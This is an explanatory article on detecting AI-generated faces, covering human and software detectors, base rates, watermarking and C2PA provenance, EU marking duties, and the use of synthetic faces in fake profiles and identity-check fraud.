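Suppose that 100 of 10,000 profile pictures are synthetic. A viewer as good as the average participant in Kim and Kim's experiment might correctly suspect 85% of the synthetic faces (H = 0.85) and wrongly suspect 15% of the real ones (F = 0.15). This viewer would suspect 85 synthetic faces and 1,485 real ones, so only about 5% of the suspected pictures would be synthetic, compared with 85% in a test where half the pictures are synthetic.

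A viewer with the rates from Kramer and colleagues' first experiment (H = 0.20, F = 0.38) would suspect 20 synthetic faces and 3,762 real ones. About 0.5% of the suspected faces would be synthetic, half the rate in the whole collection, so a face this viewer suspected would be more likely to be real than one picked at random.

Such errors can lead others to accuse real people of using a fake picture. False alarms also matter more than one would expect from laboratory scores. If training raised the first viewer's hit rate from 85% to 95% but also raised the false alarm rate from 15% to 20%, the viewer would catch 10 more synthetic faces among the 10,000 but wrongly suspect 495 more real ones. The same judgement is much more useful where synthetic faces are common, for example among accounts that other users have already reported.

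Detection is also harder in ordinary viewing than in experiments. Participants know that some faces are fake and have to decide about each one, whereas people normally assume information is authentic until something makes them suspicious, according to a theory cited by Ivory and colleagues. Gray and colleagues' trained participants spent about 3 seconds on each single face, and their super-recognisers more than 4, but someone scrolling through a feed may never consider whether a face is fake. Several experiments, including Kramer's and Miller's, excluded phone users because the portraits would have been too small, though many people see such portraits on phones.

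Outside the laboratory, people can also check an account's history or ask for a video call, although video can be synthetic too. They can easily find authentic photographs of a celebrity to compare with a suspect image. No such photographs exist for an invented person, and any other pictures on the profile may come from the same generator.

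## Can software detect generated faces?

A detector can measure differences too faint for a viewer to see, such as a brightness pattern that repeats every two pixels. It searches for traces that a generator leaves by accident, unlike a watermark detector, which reads a signal the developer added. *Spotting the Fakes* (Wang, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) sorts detectors of GAN faces into those that check physics, those that check anatomy, and neural networks that learn the differences from examples.

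Most detectors give each picture a score and label it generated if the score passes a threshold. Accuracy is the share of labels that are right. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random generated picture scores higher than a random real one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. A detector can have a perfect AUC and still mislabel many pictures. If two real pictures score 0.1 and 0.2 and two generated ones score 0.3 and 0.4, the AUC is 100%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 labels all four real, so its accuracy is 50%.

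### Mismatched eyes

When someone faces the camera and the lights are far away, both eyes reflect nearly the same scene. A GAN does not simulate lamps or corneas, so the reflections it draws can differ in number, shape or position. Hu, Li and Lyu (2020), in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, turned this into an automatic test:

1. Locate the eyes and fit a circle to the edge of each iris.
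2. Inside each circle, keep only the pixels that are much brighter than the iris. These form the highlights R_L and R_R.
3. Shift one highlight onto the other and divide the area they share by the total area they cover, |R_L ∩ R_R| / |R_L ∪ R_R|.

If the two highlights cover 30 and 20 pixels and share 10, their combined area is 40 pixels and the score is 10/40, or 0.25. Photographs from FFHQ scored clearly higher than StyleGAN2 portraits, though the researchers gave no error rate. *Eyes Tell All* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the outline of the pupil, which is often irregular in GAN faces.

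The reflection test wrongly flags a real face as generated if a lamp is very close or its light reaches only one eye, and the test cannot assess eyes without highlights. Such cues also disappear as generators improve. According to *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), early GAN faces had no reflections or only a simple white blob, a defect that StyleGAN2 largely corrected.

The fixed eye position in StyleGAN portraits is another cue. An investigator can overlay the profile pictures of a suspicious group of accounts and see whether the eyes line up. This works better for groups than for single pictures, because many real portraits are centred too. Cropping can hide the alignment. An advantage of physical cues over most trained detectors is that an investigator can show other people the evidence.

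### Traces of enlargement

StyleGAN and latent diffusion models both enlarge a small grid to make the full picture. If the enlargement leaves every second pixel slightly too dark, a row of smooth skin might have the values 200, 198, 200, 198 and so on. A viewer wouldn't notice, but a program could detect this pattern by multiplying the values alternately by +1 and −1 and adding them up. For 1,000 pixels, the total would be 500 × 2 = 1,000. Perfectly even skin would give 0, and random camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 would typically change the total by only about 2 × √1,000 = 63.

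The Fourier transform does a similar calculation for patterns of every spacing and direction, so a regular trace stands out as a bright spot in the picture's spectrum. But the trace is easy to remove. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns the whole row into 199 and barely changes how the face looks.

In *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection*, Cunha, Sotomaior and colleagues (2026) measured how much frequency traces help. They trained the same convolutional network, Xception, on different versions of 524,429 face images, including forgeries made with more than 50 techniques. On clean test images, it reached an AUC of 88.4 with ordinary pixels and 68.6 with only the strength of each frequency. On compressed, resized and blurred copies of those images, the scores fell to 60.9 and 51.7 respectively. A network that received both pixels and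 frequencies scored 65.0 on the copies, so frequency traces were more useful as an addition than on their own.

### A classifier trained on one GAN

Researchers can let a network find a cue instead of choosing one themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained an image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half of them real and half from Progressive GAN. They blurred some of these pictures and compressed some as JPEGs, each with a probability of 50%, so that the classifier could not rely only on traces that these operations destroy. They tested it on pictures from 11 generators, ten of which were not used in training.

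The table shows average precision, another score for how well a detector ranks pictures. Guessing would give about 50 and a perfect ranking 100.

| Test pictures | Trained without blur or compression | Trained with both |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| Face swaps | 98.2 | 66.3 |
| Photographs enlarged by a network | 93.6 | 63.9 |

The classifier also worked on images from StyleGAN2, which came out after the researchers had first written the paper. They concluded that the generators of the time might share systematic flaws. All 11 generators enlarged their pictures through convolutional layers, which could explain a common trace. Training on blurred and compressed images generally helped the classifier, but not with face swaps, probably because the useful evidence in them was fine detail that this training taught the network to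 ignore.

The "for now" in the title was justified. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) tested detectors of generated faces on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar datasets and processed pictures, and concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real use.

### Features from large pretrained networks

A network trained only to separate real from generated pictures can learn the quirks of its training generators and little else. Many recent detectors therefore start from a large vision network that has already learned from a huge collection of images. The developers leave this network unchanged, use it to turn each picture into a feature vector f, and train only a simple classifier on top:

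score = w · f + b

If f has 1,024 entries, training only has to find the 1,024 weights in w and the number b, so the detector is less able to memorise a generator's quirks.

A detector's performance depends heavily on which pretrained network it uses. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, put the same small classifier on top of eight networks and tested them on five generators not used in training. The mean AUC was 88.1 for CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, 94.7 for DINOv2, and 98.8 for its successor, DINOv3. The DINO networks were trained to give similar vectors to different crops and blurred versions of the same picture, which may help their features stay stable when an image is processed.

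DINOv3 was also the most robust network in the face experiment by Cunha and colleagues. With a simple classifier on top, its AUC fell from 80.9 on clean images to 72.6 on degraded ones, a much smaller drop than Xception's. It was still far from reliable. Its accuracy on the degraded images was 66.3%, compared with about 57% for labeling every image forged.

### Failure on unfamiliar generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues then built a full detector by adding a low-rank adapter to DINOv3. About 98% of the generated pictures in its training set came from a single Google model, yet the detector had a mean AUC of 96.1 across 33 generators not represented in that set. The test used about 25,000 generated pictures of many subjects and 5,000 real photographs.

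The detector failed almost completely on one of the 33 generators, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, where its AUC was 53.6, barely better than guessing. On each of the others, the AUC was at least 90. Leaving out FLUX would raise the mean by only 1.3 points, so a detector can have a high average and still fail on one generator. An older detector scored 86.5 on the same FLUX pictures, so they do contain usable traces. On Adobe Firefly, the AUC was 90.0, but the accuracy at the usual threshold was only 58.7%, because the scores of real and generated pictures had shifted relative to that threshold.

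Results on faces alone have been worse. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained six detectors on 2.2 million images from public collections of swapped, edited and generated faces. Their own design reached a mean AUC of 92.2 on older collections left out of training. They also tested all six on 8,807 faces from eight recent generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The AUCs ranged from 32.8 to 60.0, where a score below 50 means a detector tended to rate real faces as more suspicious than generated ones. The detectors caught only 9% to 44% of the generated faces. A design that uses frequency traces did best on this test.

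After further training on just five faces from each generator and an equal number of real ones, the best detector's score rose to 91.4. With 100 from each, it reached 98.8. Part of this gain may have come from learning to separate old, low-quality pictures from clean new ones, since the real faces in the test came from older collections, some of them heavily compressed.

*Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. It was trained on 2,000 photographs of Asian faces from FFHQ and 4,000 synthetic faces, half from StyleGAN and half from a diffusion model. Its accuracy averaged 96.4% across real photographs and six older generators, but fell to 64.9% on 1,000 pictures from FLUX.2. The FLUX.2 test was narrow because all the pictures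 came from the same short prompt, but the two rival detectors did worse, and one got every picture wrong. The uncertainty estimate was also unreliable on FLUX.2. The average gap between the detector's confidence and its actual accuracy was 35 percentage points, compared with about 5 on the older generators that were not used in training.

### New generators and processed pictures together

Pictures online often come from a recent generator and have been compressed by a platform. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this combination with 726 pictures each from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, and an equal number of real images for each generator. The subjects included faces, scenes, documents and web pages. Some of the generated pictures came from a prompt alone, while others were reconstructions or edits of a real image. They shrank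 all the images to 320 × 320 pixels and applied JPEG compression and mild blur.

Four recent detectors were 90.6% to 98.3% accurate on two older benchmarks, but 57.2% to 82.5% accurate on the GPT Image 2 set and 72.3% to 81.1% on the Nano Banana 2 set. Among natural images, a group that includes faces, a detector called PGC did worse than random guessing, labelling 80.6% of the real pictures as generated and missing 61.1% of those from GPT Image 2. Because the pictures were both new and degraded, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed to the drop in accuracy.

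Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They trained a detector on real photographs and pictures from just one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector uses a pretrained network, Perception Encoder, to turn each picture into a feature vector, which it treats as a direction. They sorted the training pictures into 16 groups with similar content and learned two reference directions for each group, one for real pictures and one for generated ones. If a new picture lies 50 degrees from a group's real direction and 40 degrees from its generated one, that group contributes +10 degrees to the picture's score. The detector weights the groups by how closely they resemble the picture and labels the picture "generated" if the total is zero or more.

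On four collections of pictures from social media and online art communities, this detector was right 95.0% to 98.3% of the time. Most other detectors trained on the same data scored between 46% and 75%, and the best of them reached 82.8% on one collection. PGC, which had scored 99.6% on the standard benchmark, scored only 53.4% on one of these collections. When images were compressed to a JPEG quality of 50, the new detector was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the best of the others.

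The advantage came partly from placing the threshold better. With the same features, a plain linear classifier caught 98.8% of the generated pictures but labelled 22.7% of the real ones as generated. The new method caught 98.0% and mislabelled 3.6% of the real ones. However, this balance depends on the settings. Using 64 groups instead of 16 cut accuracy on one web collection from 96.1% to 73.9%, although average precision stayed above 99. The final design uses the settings that did best on that collection, so its score there may be somewhat too high. The benchmarks contain pictures of all kinds, so a test on faces alone could give different results.

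### Asking a chatbot

A vision-language model, the kind of system behind chatbots that accept pictures, needs no special training to judge whether a portrait is real. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 such models on 198 of the portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment with human viewers. Each model was given four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time. The scores weight real and generated portraits equally.

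| Viewer | Accuracy | Real photographs called generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | Under 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 22.7% |
| Adults in their twenties | 88.5% | Not given for this age group |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 1.5% |

The best models released by June 2026 only matched adults in their twenties and thirties at telling real faces from generated ones. The two leading models, both released that July, did better than young adults. Their d′, which measures this ability separately from any bias toward one answer, was 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 2.4 for young adults. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but labeled so many real faces as generated that its accuracy was no better than a young adult's. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and labeled nearly every face as real. Human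 viewers as a group had almost no bias either way.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different labelled examples, and across all six runs the models changed their answer at least once for about a quarter of the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over the five repeats but scored only 84.5% in one of them. Some of this variation was random, since certain models changed their answers almost as often when the prompt stayed the same. A chatbot asked twice about the same portrait may therefore give different answers. The generated portraits dated from July 2025, a year before the leading models, so the results may not apply to newer generators.

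### A million profile pictures

Like a human viewer, a detector that keeps its laboratory accuracy can still be wrong about most of the pictures it flags if synthetic faces are rare. Suppose a platform has a million profile pictures, of which 500 are synthetic, an illustrative figure. Its detector catches 95% of synthetic faces and wrongly flags 2% of real ones:

- synthetic faces flagged: 0.95 × 500 = 475
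- real faces flagged: 0.02 × 999,500 = 19,990
- share of flags that are correct: 475 / (475 + 19,990) = 2.3%

Moderators would have to look through about 42 real faces for every synthetic one. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 475 of the 999,500 real faces, or about one in 2,100. Most benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. A detector with that error rate would wrongly flag only two or three of the 5,000 real photographs in the 33-generator test.

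If a new generator cut the detection rate to 40%, the platform would find 200 of the 500 synthetic faces, and about 1% of its flags would be correct. It would still flag the same number of real people.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. If another detector with the same error rates checked only the 20,465 flagged pictures, it would flag about 451 synthetic faces and 400 real ones again, so 53% of the pictures still flagged would be synthetic. But two detectors that rely on similar traces will often make the same mistakes, for example on a heavily compressed photograph. Information from outside the picture, such as the account's age and activity, is more likely to correct those errors.

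## Can generated images be marked when they are made?

A generator's developer can add evidence of origin to every picture, so nobody has to search for accidental traces afterwards. One method attaches a signed provenance record to the file, and the other hides a watermark in the pixels. OpenAI uses both. EU law also requires image generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. This requirement has applied to newer generators since August 2026 and, with narrow exceptions, to older ones since 2 December 2026.

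### A signed record

Most provenance records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. The public name for them is Content Credentials. A generator creates one in four steps:

1. Write statements about the picture, such as which program made it, when, and that a model generated it.
2. Compute a hash of the image data, a short number that changes when the data change.
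3. Sign the statements and the hash with a secret key that belongs to the developer.
4. Store the signed record in the file, with a certificate that names the owner of the key.

A checking program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate and checks whether a trusted authority issued that certificate.

Suppose a file has only three bytes, 200, 198 and 40. A crude hash might multiply them by 1, 2 and 3, add the results and keep the remainder after division by 97. The sum is 716 and the hash is 37. If someone changes the last byte to 41, the hash becomes 40 and no longer matches the record. A forger could easily find other bytes that also give 37, so real systems use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256. A SHA-256 hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with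 the same hash. The forger also cannot write a new hash into the record, because the signature covers it.

If someone crops the portrait in another program that supports the standard, that program writes a new record with a new hash and keeps the old record as part of the picture's history. A viewer can then learn that one program generated the face and another cropped it.

The check makes practically no errors by chance, but it works only if the picture still has its record. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that records can disappear when people upload, download, convert, resize or screenshot a picture. A screenshot is a new file without the old record. Many pictures therefore lose their history without anyone intending to hide it.

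### A mark in the pixels

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, a program raises or lowers each of a million pixels by one brightness level out of 255, following a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel by the matching +1 or −1, and adds the results, as in the test for traces of enlargement. The mark adds 1,000,000 to the total, while the original picture, if its brightness has a standard deviation of 50, typically adds or subtracts only about 50,000.

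A fixed pattern like this is fragile, since the detector has to know which entry belongs to which pixel. Newer systems train neural networks to make marks that tolerate common changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the one that Google DeepMind built. An encoder network f adds the mark to a finished picture x, and a decoder network g judges whether a picture has a mark. Training looks for the pair of networks that minimises the average of

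ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and τ is a randomly chosen change such as compression, rotation or a colour filter. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition limits the visible difference d between the marked and unmarked pictures to ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

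The encoder adds the watermark after an image is generated, so Google can use the same watermark for all its generators and keep using it when a model is replaced. The mark can also hold a short message, for instance to distinguish one generator from another. Black-and-white pictures and images with few colours are among the hardest to mark invisibly.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 kinds of everyday change. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the strongest version of each change. The table shows the share of marked pictures that the detector found.

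| Changes to the picture | SynthID-O | Best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Geometric changes, full strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combined changes, full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

People who checked 1,000 generated images for visible faults also found that SynthID-O added fewer than the other methods. But Google ran this test itself, and "full strength" means the top of the range its researchers chose. OpenAI, which also uses SynthID, is more cautious in its help pages. It expects the mark to survive light edits and some crops and screenshots, but warns that heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

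If all 500 synthetic faces in the earlier example of a million profile pictures had a mark, this detector would find nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 real faces. A third of its flags would be correct, compared with 2.3% for the mark-free detector. If only 100 of the 500 had a mark, the share of correct flags would fall to 9%. A platform could choose a stricter threshold to flag fewer real faces, but the detector would then miss more marks.

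These figures cover ordinary handling of pictures, not deliberate attacks, which are harder to withstand. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive. Removing the mark is only one of the threats they consider. An attacker could also forge the mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it as generated.

### Which generators add marks

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. Images from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API now have both, except those from a few older models that OpenAI plans to retire. Google puts SynthID on all its AI imagery, and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. It also supports C2PA. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as other SynthID partners.

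The two methods complement each other because a record can describe how a picture was made and edited, while a watermark contains little information but is more likely to stay with the picture. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both, but only those that OpenAI issued. If it finds neither, a portrait could still have come from another company's generator.

### What a mark cannot establish

A missing mark does not prove that a portrait is a photograph. If half of 200 portraits are synthetic and 60% of the synthetic ones have a readable mark, then 140 portraits have no mark, and 40 of those are synthetic. In this example, a missing mark lowers the chance that a portrait is synthetic only from 50% to 29%. It is even weaker evidence when the person who supplied the portrait had reason to choose a generator that doesn't add marks.

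Users of open-weight models can easily avoid marking their images, because they can leave out a separate marking step like SynthID's along with the other checks. Some watermarks form during generation, so a developer could build one into the model it publishes, but users could still alter their copy of the model. Gowal and colleagues list security for open models among the problems that still need work.

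If OpenAI's detector finds a mark, one of the company's tools probably processed the picture, but the result does not show how much the tool changed. A real portrait with a new background can have the same watermark as an entirely invented face. The mark also does not identify the user or the prompt.

A valid record can only confirm who signed the statements and whether the file has changed since, not that the depicted event took place. Knowing that a picture is synthetic may also not be enough to judge whether it is being misused. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that was openly labelled as AI-generated. The authorities still detained the person who published it, because the emergency was false.

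### Why marking still helps

Many people who spread false pictures use the most convenient service and do not try to hide it. Google's watermark detector helped expose a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital, according to Wu and colleagues. Because a few large companies produce so many images, their marks can establish where many pictures came from. A positive result is also more specific than an ordinary detector's score suggesting that an image is fake, because it links the image to a company or group of companies that use the mark.

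Real photographs can also be marked. Camera manufacturers and news organisations use the C2PA standard to certify where their pictures came from. A camera that supports the standard can sign a photograph when it is taken, using a key stored in the device. An honest photographer wants to keep this record, whereas someone who passes off a generated face as real wants to remove any record that it was generated. A newsroom could ask for signed originals and do further checks on any picture without a signature.

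Checking for a camera signature cannot work as a general test, since older photographs and pictures from cameras without the feature have none. A signed photograph may also show a screen or print with a synthetic face on it. The signature would still be valid, because the camera recorded what was in front of it.

### The duty to mark in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect them. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

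The EU duty to mark generated images has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, gave providers of generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. Nobody has to label content from before August, so a large stock of unmarked faces will stay in circulation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

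The Act demands marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically possible, without naming a technique. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, is more definite. It asks companies to combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, which points out that only C2PA currently fits the description of the metadata. Companies that sign the code also promise to:

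- keep existing marks, where feasible, when their systems transform a marked picture
- forbid users in their terms to strip the metadata deliberately
- offer the public a free way to check for their marks
- make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027.

Fact-checkers now have to upload a suspicious portrait to one company's tool after another. The code's last promise addresses this: either a shared system would send the query to the right detector, or the picture would carry a readable sign identifying which detector to use. The IPTC judges that no existing technique meets all four of the Act's criteria.

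By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and ByteDance were not on the European Commission's list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duty, but must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

This scheme only partly covers the use of open-weight models. The duty applies to providers of AI systems, such as a company that builds a portrait app around a downloaded model. Developers of the underlying models can sign the code to help such companies comply. But the Act does not cover a person who uses a model for purely personal purposes, even to make deepfakes and post them on social media.

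### What viewers see

People scrolling through a feed cannot see a machine-readable mark. The AI Act therefore separately requires organisations and professionals who use a generator to disclose a deepfake clearly to viewers, no later than when they first see it, and they cannot rely on the watermark to do this. The European Commission's definition of a deepfake includes realistic people who could plausibly exist, so an invented face can qualify if it would falsely appear to be authentic. A more discreet notice is enough for evidently artistic or satirical works. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers an optional icon in three variants.

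Platforms can turn hidden marks into visible labels if their own processing does not remove the marks first. Meta said in 2024 that it would follow the C2PA standard and show the information to users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. China's rules require services that generate or distribute synthetic content to disclose that it is synthetic.

YouTube announced automatic labels in May 2026. In an online discussion that Wu and colleagues cite, people worried that YouTube would label conventional edits as AI-generated and miss synthetic videos, and asked how creators could appeal. For portraits, a single yes-or-no label can't easily resolve the first concern, because phone cameras and editing programs already use neural networks to brighten faces and smooth skin.

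## How are synthetic faces used to fake an identity?

Someone faking an identity needs a face in at least two situations. A portrait makes an online account seem more like a person, and a bank that opens accounts by smartphone asks for a selfie to compare with a passport. A face that belongs to nobody is ideal for the online account. The bank's check requires a face that matches a particular document, so fraudsters trying to pass it mostly use real people's faces, sometimes swapped or blended.

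### A profile picture with no earlier copy

A reverse image search can expose an account that uses a stolen photograph, but not one that uses a newly generated face. An operator who uses the same generated face on several accounts loses this advantage, because the search can then find the copies on the other accounts.

The network that Facebook removed in late 2019 had more than 900 accounts, pages and groups. It had spent over $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald Trump, according to *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024). Investigators have since found many similar networks that appeared to serve state interests.

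Individuals and businesses have had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024) cites a February 2020 CNN report about a high school student who invented a candidate for that year's US elections. Twitter verified the candidate's account. The paper also cites a 2022 NPR report on generated faces on LinkedIn, where users expect to hear from strangers about work.

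Criminals also use false faces to win a victim's trust before asking for money. In March 2026 an English court sentenced two men to 27 months each for their part in a fraud that was tied to overseas romance scammers and used deepfakes to deceive victims (McGachy, 2026, *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money*).

### How many profile pictures are generated?

Ricker and colleagues collected 14,989,385 profile pictures from Twitter accounts that posted during nine days in March 2023, leaving out accounts with the default picture. A filter discarded the 57% in which it found no face or only a small one, and a classifier scored the rest. The researchers had trained the classifier on generated faces from This Person Does Not Exist and real photographs from FFHQ, uploading both to Twitter and downloading them again so that they carried the traces of Twitter's processing.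 The real examples also included profile pictures of users with very many followers. The classifier flagged 7,723 pictures, or 0.052% of those collected.

At such a low rate, most detectors would flag far more real people than generated ones. Ricker and colleagues avoided this by looking for faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, and flagging only pictures that scored about 0.99 or higher out of 1. They estimated that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were real, or about 108 mistakes among 15 million pictures, and that the classifier missed about 3% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Correcting for both errors changes the total only slightly, from 7,723 to about 7,850 (7,723 × 0.986/0.97). However, these error rates depend on the researchers' own labels, and they left out 90 of the 1,000 pictures they inspected because they couldn't decide whether the faces were real.

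Yang and colleagues relied on the fixed position of the eyes in GAN portraits. They scaled each picture to a width and height of 1 and computed

G = (‖L − L₀‖ + ‖R − R₀‖) / (2√2)

where L and R are the positions of the two eyes, and L₀ and R₀ are their usual positions in GAN portraits. If the left eye is 0.03 from its usual position and the right eye is 0.01 from its own, G = 0.04/2.83 = 0.014, which is under the limit of 0.02 that the researchers chose.

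Of 254,275 users active on 1 June 2023, 1,181 had a picture under this limit. Two of the researchers inspected all of these pictures and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be generated and 113 were at least likely to be, or 0.021% to 0.044% of the active users. More than nine in ten of the pictures were not judged likely to be generated, so anyone who relied on eye position alone would have accused mostly real users. At these rates, the 40 million accounts active on one day in 2022 would include between 8,537 and 17,864 with generated faces.

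The two results are closer than they look, because a single network of 1,579 accounts, nearly all created within five days in February 2023, makes up a fifth of Ricker and colleagues' total. Without it, their rate would be 0.041%, which is within the other study's range. The rate therefore depends heavily on which operations are active in a given week.

Both studies also searched only for GAN faces and could miss pictures that users had cropped or tilted. Their counts are lower bounds for 2023. They are of little use for 2026, because current generators do not place the eyes in a fixed position. Twitter, now called X, has also ended the free data access that made the counts possible. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports a much higher share, 12.33%, for images in X posts about a US election. That figure does not update the counts for profile pictures, because it covers posted images of every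 kind and a tenth of the users who shared generated images were responsible for 80% of them.

### What the accounts did

The operators of the large network gave their accounts German-sounding names. About 95% had exactly 106 followers and followed exactly two other accounts. Their posts addressed a user, strung together unrelated English words and ended with a Chinese hashtag that means "This is really useful". Ricker and colleagues suspect that the links in these posts led to malicious websites, but the links no longer worked when the researchers checked them.

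Other accounts promoted giveaways, cryptocurrencies and pornography, and some argued about the war in Ukraine, vaccination or elections. Yang and colleagues studied 1,420 known accounts with GAN faces more closely. A group of 1,066 reposted messages from the same set of users, and 246 replied to strangers with fake screenshots of Elon Musk's posts that sent readers to scam sites. Another 67 used ChatGPT to write their replies, which the researchers discovered because some replies contained phrases like "as an AI language model".

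Few of these accounts had a large audience. In Ricker and colleagues' collection, the median account with a generated face had 60 followers, compared with 165 for the others. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with generated faces but only 5% of a comparison group. Mass behaviour seems to have exposed many of them, regardless of their faces. In Yang and colleagues' collection, Twitter had suspended all 1,066 accounts in one group by December 2023, but only 14.9% of the rest.

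### How a remote identity check works

Banks and public services increasingly verify people through their phones. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the typical sequence:

1. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card.
2. The phone reads the document's contactless chip, if that is possible.
3. The applicant takes a selfie, and software compares it with the portrait in the document.

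The software usually turns both faces into embeddings and accepts the match if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, say 0.4. Someone who has aged eight years and grown a beard since the passport photograph might score only 0.5. A bank that raised the threshold to 0.6 would keep out more impostors but would also reject this customer. Any workable threshold therefore lets through some faces that only partly match the photograph.

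A match also doesn't show that the person is present, since a printed copy of the passport portrait would match almost perfectly. The liveness check is meant to confirm the person's presence. Some programs look for signs of paper or a screen, such as glare, a visible edge or the grid of a display. Others require randomly chosen movements. If the program requires three turns of the head, each in one of four directions, a recording made in advance has a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of matching the sequence. But a live face swap can follow the instructions, because a real person makes the movements and the software changes only the face.

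### Where a false face can enter

A false face can enter a bank's identity check through the document photograph, the camera view or the data stream. Biometric Update, a biometrics industry news site, notes that the document around a false portrait may be genuine or entirely synthetic. If a forger puts the same invented face in the document and the selfie, the comparison succeeds because it tests only whether the two faces match. The bank must then detect the forgery from the document or other records.

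In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera something other than their own live face, such as a mask, a print or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, false video replaces the camera's picture inside the system. A program that looks for the edge or glare of a screen will find neither in injected video. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents, likewise notes that injected pictures of documents can bypass checks designed for paper and cameras. Video interviews are vulnerable too, since the interviewer sees only the incoming video.

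Independent tests of these defences are scarce. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested age checks on adult websites in Europe and found that presentation attacks succeeded against 5 of the 10 providers that estimate age from a selfie, and that injection worked more often. These checks don't compare the selfie with a document portrait, so the results show only how well providers recognise a false selfie, which identity checks must also do.

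### Why one portrait can match two people

Fraud with a face morph begins when someone applies for a passport with a portrait blended from their own face and an accomplice's. If the government accepts the portrait, it issues a genuine passport that both people may be able to use.

Let a and b be the embeddings of two unrelated people, each with length 1 and with a cosine similarity of 0 to each other. Their sum has length √2, so the midpoint, rescaled to length 1, is m = (a + b)/√2. Its similarity to the first person is

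cos(m, a) = (a · a + b · a)/√2 = (1 + 0)/√2 = 0.71,

and its similarity to the second is the same. With a threshold of 0.4, m matches both with plenty to spare. The midpoint of n unrelated people has a similarity of 1/√n to each of them. For six people that is 0.41, so in this idealised geometry one portrait could match six strangers.

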